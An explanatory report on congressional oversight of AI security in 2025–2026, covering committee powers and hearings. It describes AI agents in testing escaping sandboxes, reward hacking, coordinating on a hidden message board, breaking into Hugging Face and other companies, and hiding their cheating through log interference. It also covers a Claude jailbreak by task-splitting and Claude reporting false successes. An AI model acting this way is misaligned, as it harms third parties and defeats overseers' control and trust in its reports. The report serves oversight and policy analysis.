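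A company or agency can say things in a private briefing that it would not put in a letter. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a briefing request to OpenAI from Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. A company has more reason to accept an invitation from a chair, who can call a hearing if it refuses. In classified briefings, intelligence agencies can describe which foreign groups are trying to get model weights and how those groups operate. But members can't repeat what they hear, and staff without clearance can't attend, so few people could notice an error or omission.

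Hearings put claims on the public record and let members question a company's executives alongside its critics. They work less well for technical detail, because each member has only a few minutes for questions and an executive who explained exactly how the company limits outgoing data would help thieves. Committees can close a hearing for sensitive testimony, but they then lose the publicity that makes hearings useful.

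The chair also chooses most of the witnesses. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*, complained that the June hearing on AI security had witnesses from companies and civil society but none from CISA or any other federal agency. Without agency witnesses, members could hardly judge how the government was handling the problem.

### Interviews, subpoenas and contempt

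In a transcribed interview, committee lawyers question a witness in private, often for hours, and keep a full record. The witness attends voluntarily and usually doesn't take an oath. A deposition is similar but sworn, and a committee with the necessary authority can compel it. The Congressional Research Service notes that privacy may encourage candour and that committees can learn which witnesses have useful information before holding a hearing. Both methods suit AI security well, because the engineers who control access to model weights are rarely public figures. However, both are slow, and the public may never see the transcript.

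A subpoena is the first tool on this scale that a company is legally required to obey. A committee could use one to get records of who has copied a model's weights, reports from specialists who tried to break in, and messages about a test that went wrong. In the House, most committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do so without that member's consent. Other chairs generally need that consent or a committee vote.

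A company that receives a congressional subpoena normally can't ask a court to cancel it. To contest it, the company has to refuse to comply and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce it. But if a committee subpoenas a developer's records from its cloud provider, the developer might be able to sue to keep the provider from complying, as President Trump did with his banks. In either case, the committee has to know roughly what records exist before it can ask for them.

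If a witness still refuses, Congress can respond in three ways:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The House or Senate refers the case to a federal prosecutor, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison | The Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and a conviction doesn't produce the documents |
| Civil lawsuit | A court orders the witness to comply | It takes time, and the House's right to sue is less certain than the Senate's |
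| Inherent contempt | The chamber has its own officer arrest and hold the witness | Neither chamber seems to have used it since the 1930s |

A 1978 law lets the Senate sue private parties who defy its subpoenas. The House has no such law. Its committees have sued successfully, but a long case over testimony from a former White House lawyer ended in a settlement that left partly open whether they can sue without one. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations therefore seems best able to force an AI company to hand over records, since its chair can issue a subpoena alone and the Senate can ask a court to enforce it.

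The Senate has gone to court before to enforce a subpoena against a technology executive. In October 2015 the subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, head of the advertising site Backpage, who objected on free speech grounds. The Senate sued, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply in August 2016, about ten months after the subpoena. That is quick for litigation, but AI changes faster. In 2026 Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in less time. A House subpoena also lapses when each two-year Congress ends, which gives a reluctant company a reason to delay.

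### Tools aimed at agencies

Congress has more direct control over agencies, which depend on it for their money and legal powers.

Congress can pass a law requiring an agency to report every year or whenever a particular event occurs. Such a law could make CAISI resume publishing its findings and name the developers that had refused a test. But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it could report only on what the companies had let it see. Agencies also deliver many reports late, and committee staff don't read them all.

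The GAO can send auditors into an agency for months and has a legal right to see the agency's records. In December 2024 it reported that none of the agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure had measured both how likely a harmful event was and how much damage it would do. The GAO also updates its list of high-risk government programmes about every two years, at the start of a new Congress, and committees use the list to choose subjects for hearings. But the GAO audits the government and has no general right to inspect a private developer's servers. Agencies can also go years without acting on its recommendations.

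Through appropriations, the annual laws that fund the government, Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget and forbid spending for a particular purpose. Doubling CAISI's $10 million budget would add a trivial amount to federal spending and could pay for many more testers. But funding doesn't guarantee that an administration will keep the staff to use it. Thompson said CISA had lost more than 1,000 people since early 2025.

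The Senate also confirms the heads of CISA, NIST and the NSA. Senators can refuse to move a nomination until the nominee promises, for example, regular briefings on attacks against AI developers. *Democrats' midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that Democrats will control these hearings from January 2027. A president can avoid the pressure by leaving an acting official in charge, and acting directors ran CISA for most of 2025. The head of CAISI doesn't need Senate confirmation.

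The annual defence bill authorises military programmes. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach measures that might never get a vote alone. Congress used the bill to create the post of National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The bill is probably the most likely way for Congress to turn the findings of an AI security investigation into law. However, a small group of senior members negotiates the final text, mostly in private, and can drop a provision without explanation. The bill also suits measures that concern the Pentagon and its suppliers better than duties for every AI developer.

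### Which committees have a claim

A committee can use compulsory powers only on subjects that its chamber has assigned to it. AI security touches many of them.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| NIST and CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
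| Consumer protection and the FTC | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Military systems and the NSA | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| Computer crime and trade secrets | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| The government's own computer systems | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
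| Chinese theft and distillation | Select committee on China | No dedicated committee |
| Agency budgets | Appropriations | Appropriations |

That makes 17 committees, not counting subcommittees. The subcommittees' responsibilities can look odd. *Rogue AI* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on attacks by AI agents, took place in a subcommittee that otherwise handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), on cyber incidents involving AI, came under two subcommittees, one for cybersecurity and one for economic growth, energy and regulation.

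The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to develop a national cyber strategy, thought this division of oversight among committees was a serious weakness. In March 2020 it proposed a permanent select committee on cybersecurity in the House and a select committee in the Senate, like the committees that oversee the intelligence agencies. Members and staff would build knowledge over years, and agencies would answer mainly to one committee in each chamber. Congress adopted many of the commission's other ideas but not this one, which would have required existing chairs to give up some power.

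Evidence supports the commission's view. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security reported to 88 committees and subcommittees. A 2014 study by the political scientists Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin, based on a survey of federal executives, found that the more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had over it compared with the White House. Agencies with many overseers receive conflicting demands, and each committee can leave the dull work to another. This also hampers legislation, since several committees may each have to approve part of a bill.

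The case for letting committees' jurisdictions overlap is that a single committee may fail to investigate. Its chair may have no interest in the subject, or may get too close to the companies and agencies concerned. When several committees have jurisdiction, one unwilling chair can't block every inquiry. Committees also have different expertise. Distillation, for example, is a computer security problem, but investigating it also requires an understanding of export controls and Chinese industrial policy. Even if Congress created a cybersecurity committee, members would still have to decide whether poisoned training data belonged to it or to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST.

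Overlap among committees seems to help Congress investigate more than it helps Congress act, because an investigation needs only one determined chair, while passing a law or steadily supervising CISA requires agreement. The administration can make the division worse by moving work between agencies. In June 2026, Thompson objected that the Treasury Secretary was leading a new clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, a job he thought belonged to CISA. Such a move also takes the work away from what the Homeland Security committees usually oversee.

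Committees can work together without new institutions. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that three House committees had scheduled a transcribed interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 1 December 2026, in an inquiry into chip exports. Committees could investigate the theft of model weights in the same way if their chairs cooperated.

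### How Congress finds out what to ask

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared congressional oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example in yearly budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it relies on outsiders to report a problem and then responds. Congress can't patrol the inside of an AI company, so it depends heavily on alarms.

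Oversight is difficult partly because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, and sharing the details with a committee risks disclosure. A committee can receive material in confidence, but a majority can usually vote to release it, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over their official work. A cautious company will therefore offer only a general description.

Committee staff also have little time to specialise. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions, and the GAO has since taken over only part of that work. Getting the logs from OpenAI would have resolved little without people able to interpret them. Even the specialists who examined the Hugging Face incident used AI to analyse the material and, according to Casar, could not rule out errors.

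Members therefore start from what others have published. At least eight of the 23 questions to OpenAI referred to news reports or the company's own statements. Members would have been unlikely to ask about an event that neither a journalist nor the company had mentioned.

Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident, and METR's president later testified at the Senate's September hearing. Casar objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Evaluators can report honestly on what they saw even when the company chooses them and limits their access, but what they see still depends on the company.

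Insiders know where investigators should look. The members had asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. House Democrats later wrote, citing the New York Times, that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the members complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

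That later letter, dated 29 October, was mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

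The three said that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported that they feared a "chilling" effect on colleagues.

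Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages make OpenAI's suspicion understandable, but they may also have erased the evidence that would clear the researchers. Insiders are among the most dangerous threats to model weights, so any developer that takes security seriously needs strict rules about what staff can tell outsiders. The same rules can keep Congress from learning that the security is poor. A confidential channel to committee staff with the right clearance would help with both problems, but only if employees trust it. Federal law protects the right of government employees to give information to Congress but has no equally general protection for people who work at AI companies.

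In the October letter, 20 Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and sent 11 sets of questions. Like the earlier letters, this one relied on the company's willingness to answer.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Their committee chairs will choose the subjects of hearings, invite most of the witnesses and decide when to issue subpoenas. The change is especially sharp in the House, where the minority has few powers of its own. An old law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from federal agencies, but it doesn't cover companies.

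Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath and that only the Republican Speaker could arrange this. A willing committee chair could also have done so, but the chairs were Republicans too. From January, a Democratic chair can send OpenAI the same questions with a subpoena.

Democrats began preparing for oversight soon after the election. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) announced that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had told the recipients to preserve their records. The minority can't enforce such a notice, but a company that deleted files after receiving one would find it harder to claim later that it had done so innocently. Federal News Network's *DHS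 to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) listed staffing cuts at CISA among the Democrats' subjects for investigation, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, added limits on AI.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 2 December House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and seek new security rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The two positions are compatible, and a committee could usefully investigate both.

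Some investigative powers don't carry over automatically from one Congress to the next. The House has passed a resolution in each Congress giving most committees the power to take depositions, so the new majority will have to renew that power. The majority will also have to decide whether to continue the select committee on China, which has led much of the work on distillation.

Republicans keep control of the executive branch. President Trump can veto bills, and his appointees will still run CISA, NIST and the Justice Department. If the House held an AI executive in contempt, a Justice Department prosecutor would decide whether to bring the case. The Senate could avoid the prosecutor by suing the company, but it would still have to wait for a judge to rule.

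## What Congress asked and learned, 2025 to 2026

Congress held four main hearings on AI and cybersecurity between December 2025 and early December 2026. The first two dealt mostly with what hackers could do with AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. After that, members began to ask how well AI companies control their own systems.

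### A spying campaign run through Claude

On 17 December 2025, two House Homeland Security subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services. Anthropic had recently reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's Logan Graham testified that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, official transcript, 2026). The group broke into only a handful of its targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that had not happened, so people had to check its results.

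Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, stressed that nobody had broken into Anthropic or altered Claude's code. The campaign's operators did attack the AI system itself in one way, by jailbreaking it. They told Claude they were doing legitimate security tests and split the work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. Two months later, Anthropic described much the same tactic when it accused three Chinese companies of distillation.

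Josh Brecheen, the Republican chair of one of the subcommittees, asked how Congress could help the Department of Homeland Security counter such attacks, and admitted that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss them. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, called for a ten-year extension of the 2015 information-sharing act, which was due to expire the next month, and criticised the sale of advanced chips to China. No member mentioned the theft of model weights in an opening statement.

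Graham's written statement did bring up attacks on the developers, in a single sentence saying that all American frontier laboratories are targets for infiltration. Graham asked for three things:

- faster government testing of models, with a law to make CAISI's role permanent
- better channels for AI companies and the government to share information about threats
- more effort to get capable models into the hands of defenders, which would also bring Anthropic customers

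Government testing expanded in 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with more developers. But the executive branch arranged the expansion, and the tests remained voluntary. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in a written statement for CISA officials to appear soon.

### Closed briefings in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Both companies had new models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had withheld its model, Mythos Preview, from the public, and OpenAI was giving different groups of users different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

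A committee aide told a reporter that the briefings covered what such models meant for critical infrastructure and the White House's accusation that China was distilling American models. It is not publicly known whether the companies described how they protect their own weights or discussed only what their models can do. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, said such meetings help Congress ask "the right questions", but the June hearing offered little sign that the staff had learned much about the companies' own security.

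A demonstration the same week got a stronger public reaction. It showed members how jailbroken models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary", and Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

### Distillation and poisoned data in June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. It called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable models. Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee discussed the order at length two days later (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

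Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to the highest bidder instead of warning the government and large companies first. He wanted mandatory vetting before release. Jack Cable, whose company Corridor sells security for AI coding tools, preferred the voluntary approach because models with public weights were only a couple of months behind, so attackers would soon have similar abilities anyway. Magaziner answered that large banks had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws they hadn't known about.

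The two positions are closer than they sounded. If public models catch up in a few months, vetting can't keep these abilities away from attackers for long, but the 30 days Magaziner mentioned would still give defenders time to fix the worst flaws in their systems.

Members also disagreed about which agency should do the vetting. The order gave the Treasury the leading role, while a draft bill would have chosen the Commerce Department. Magaziner recalled that when the committee questioned the Secretary of Homeland Security the day before, a senior Republican had said Congress originally had CISA in mind for such work. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, praised the expertise CAISI had built.

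Protecting AI systems came up in two exchanges. Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked Google's Sandra Joyce how to secure AI systems against adversaries who manipulate models or poison data. Joyce talked about Chinese hackers in American infrastructure, Google's published threat reports and the security staff inside Google DeepMind, but didn't explain how Google checks its training data. Fong's five minutes ran out, and in the next round he asked about Chinese models instead.

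Meserole's answers on distillation were more useful. He said the gap between the leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and he thought distillation was part of the reason. Detecting it requires information that is spread across many companies. Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it.

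Congress could remove that obstacle, which also complicates the data sharing that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September.

Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous AI system guarding a city's water supply made a bad decision. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, didn't know. Seven weeks later, OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into another company.

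### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's internal infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They could not reach the internet directly but could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

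The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start using the server as a message board. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
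| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the server. OpenAI finds the takeover, repairs the server and restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet and rebuild the message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online, and shares them. |
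| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems and spread through them. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects agents attacking its own network and begins to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face. |
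| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

News accounts differ on whose models took part. Johnson wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report names only two models, both its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Why the warning came late

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion nine days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among the main findings that OpenAI had not known about the breach.

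OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The takeover of the package server in early July was an even clearer warning. OpenAI's security staff fixed the flaw and reported it to the company that makes the server software, but the leaders in charge didn't know how important the message board was, though another team had seen agents using it in May.

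A law requiring companies to report incidents would have changed very little if its deadline started when OpenAI made the connection, because OpenAI warned Hugging Face that same day. A legal duty to investigate serious alarms, or to stop a test while investigating them, could have prevented the break-in.

### What the intrusion cost

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator access to a larger group. They also downloaded four private code repositories, collected passwords and keys for other internal services, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

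An agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change. Hugging Face never released the change, and the company said in its July disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Such tampering could have spread a poisoned model to everyone who downloaded it.

The agents also used an account on each of four other online services, two of them only to read data. They also took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, although Modal said its own platform remained secure.

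OpenAI also suffered a serious breach. Its agents carried out a software supply chain attack by replacing a trusted piece of software on the package server with their own version, though OpenAI found no sign that any other program had run it. The agents later gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers and may have exposed part of the company's internal network to the internet. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. It locked away the research model's weights and promised to isolate its tests better and control access to model weights more tightly.

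### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blamed the models' training as well as the design of the test. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym and concluded that Hugging Face might host them. Developers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system, and that these attempts had become more common during training.

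Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

Much of the cheating didn't help the agents, most of which already had the correct answers. They had concluded from a public description of ExploitGym that the grading software would also check how they got the answers, so they kept looking for the intended solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

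OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The weakness resembles the one behind prompt injection, but here the text came from another agent.

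OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognised the intrusion as unsafe activity, but the company was not using that monitoring on its most capable research model.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

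The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but Anthropic judged that they had discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, unlike in the OpenAI case, where some agents tried to cover up their cheating. But Anthropic's four cases don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Four leading developers made related mistakes within a few months, so poor discipline at OpenAI cannot fully explain them. Tests of hacking ability have become dangerous in themselves,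 and the companies had not secured them well enough for that danger.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the Senate hearing to examine attacks by AI agents. The day before the hearing, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged the government to evaluate systemic failures as a step toward meaningful regulation. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the Friday before the hearing and that the company had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI could have offered to send someone else or agreed to a later date.

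With no one from OpenAI at the hearing, senators relied on outsiders, including Chris Painter of METR, one of the research groups that had investigated the incident. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said under oath that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

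According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, an even shorter period than the one Representative Greg Casar had complained about, which started on 26 June. Both periods leave out the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

Hawley's main question was who should pay for harm. He wanted AI companies to follow the rule "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered that state negligence and product liability law might already apply. But he said criminal laws often require proof of a person's intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Ohm recommended strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have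 to prove carelessness.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, not just before its release. He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, because investigators had used it to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't follow, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model's reasoning drift partly out of English. If this drift continues, a future committee could obtain a company's complete logs and still not understand them.

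Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of much larger groups of agents once companies automate their own research. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The forecast is personal and uncertain, but the concern about supervising such groups doesn't depend on the exact date.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told senators at the hearing that someone had used AI to try to break into the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The AI pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed its default passwords and the attempt failed. He asked for a clearer federal point of contact for operators under attack.

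Several senators worried that strict rules would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Rules requiring better containment of tests wouldn't force anyone to stop building models, so the argument about China has less force against them.

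Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that companies may never report many of these incidents and that voluntary commitments were not enough. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

### The House hearing of 2 December

The House Oversight Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on 2 December 2026, after Democrats had won the midterm elections. Members had a long list of incidents to discuss. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies that build models capable of such break-ins must secure the systems those models run on. The witnesses mostly supported that aim but disagreed about whether Congress needed to pass a new law.

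Morgan Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to require tests for dangerous hacking abilities before release, reports of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators. Nicholas Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, focused on reporting. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* describes Leiserson's concern that CISA had still not implemented a 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure. Until CISA does, the government gets only partial information about incidents at private companies.

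Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, argued for using existing law. Chilson objected to calling the agents "rogue" because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the tests. The law can require those people to take reasonable care. Chilson left some room for a new duty on developers to reduce grave risks if current law gives them too little reason to do so.

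Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress wrote new ones. He warned that a regulation might take two or three years to develop, and that the technology would look entirely different by then. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, suggested that private organisations might need to lead.

OpenAI's own report supports Chilson on the facts. OpenAI staff gave many test machines the same login to the package server, included tasks that no model had ever solved, and let the test continue after an alarm. Calling the result "rogue AI" makes those choices easier to overlook. But existing law may still not be enough, because courts and the FTC usually act after harm has occurred and depend on someone discovering it. Hugging Face had the skill to notice the intruder and was willing to tell the public, but a small water utility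 might not have noticed or disclosed the intrusion.

A law that required more testing without rules for containing the tests could lead to more incidents. OpenAI was running the kind of test that Plummer wants Congress to require when the agents escaped from it. Testing only before release would also have missed the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. Hobbhahn's proposal to evaluate models throughout development fits the incident better, particularly if developers also had to report serious internal failures.

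Burlison's point about delay is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into law. It is less convincing against a duty to report break-ins, which would still make sense even if the models changed completely.

### Overseeing a discovery that must stay secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, and Congress can't fully discuss the discovery in public.

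The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses didn't affect newer American encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

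Members of Congress can't judge the claim that there is no immediate threat unless they know which algorithms are weak. But publishing the details could help attackers before people have replaced the vulnerable software. After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It also saw no immediate threat. So outside specialists can check such a claim without making the method public. Congress could do something similar through classified briefings, but it would need cleared staff who understand the mathematics.

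Congress can learn much of what it needs to know without being told the secret. Members could ask when each company made the discovery and how soon it told the government. They could also ask which federal systems still use older cryptography, when agencies will replace it, and how many people have access to the method. Changing to newer standards protects future messages but not encrypted ones that an adversary has already copied. Ogles warned about this kind of collection at the December 2025 hearing, although he was worried about quantum computers.

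The discovery also makes the security of the models more important. A model that found a weakness once could probably find it again, so anyone who stole its weights might get the attack as well. Stealing notes that describe the attack would be easier, because a mathematical method could fit in an email.

The House cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December with "encryption risks" in its title. The House Committee on Homeland Security's notice, *Not If, But When*, lists as witnesses the chief executive of Dragos, the policy chief of Armadin, the head of a coalition for industrial cybersecurity and a fellow at the AI Now Institute. They can discuss whether power and water companies are ready for a major incident. But none of them comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or the NSA, so members would need a closed session with other witnesses to examine the discovery itself.

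### Who testified and what changed

Seventeen witnesses appeared at the four hearings, none of them a serving official from CISA, CAISI, the NSA or any other federal agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security appeared before the House committee the day before the June hearing, which gave Congress some access to the administration, but a secretary can't replace the specialists who test models or investigate attacks. Thompson asked for CISA witnesses in December 2025. In June, Ogles called CISA's work under the new executive order "a central oversight question", but the witness list for 10 December again includes no serving official.

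Only three of the 17 witnesses worked for companies that build frontier models: Graham from Anthropic, and Joyce and Royal Hansen from Google. OpenAI sent nobody, even though its agents had caused the incident that most shaped the last two hearings. Members therefore heard from people who study OpenAI or compete with it, but from no one with inside knowledge of its current security.

Members spent most of the first two hearings on defending other systems against AI, with distillation the main exception. The autumn hearings came closer to the security of AI systems, because agents that can take over their developer's servers threaten the developer too. But members focused on the harm to outsiders and gave little attention to attacks on training data or the theft of weights. That is understandable, since the break-ins had real victims, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state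 has stolen a frontier model's weights.

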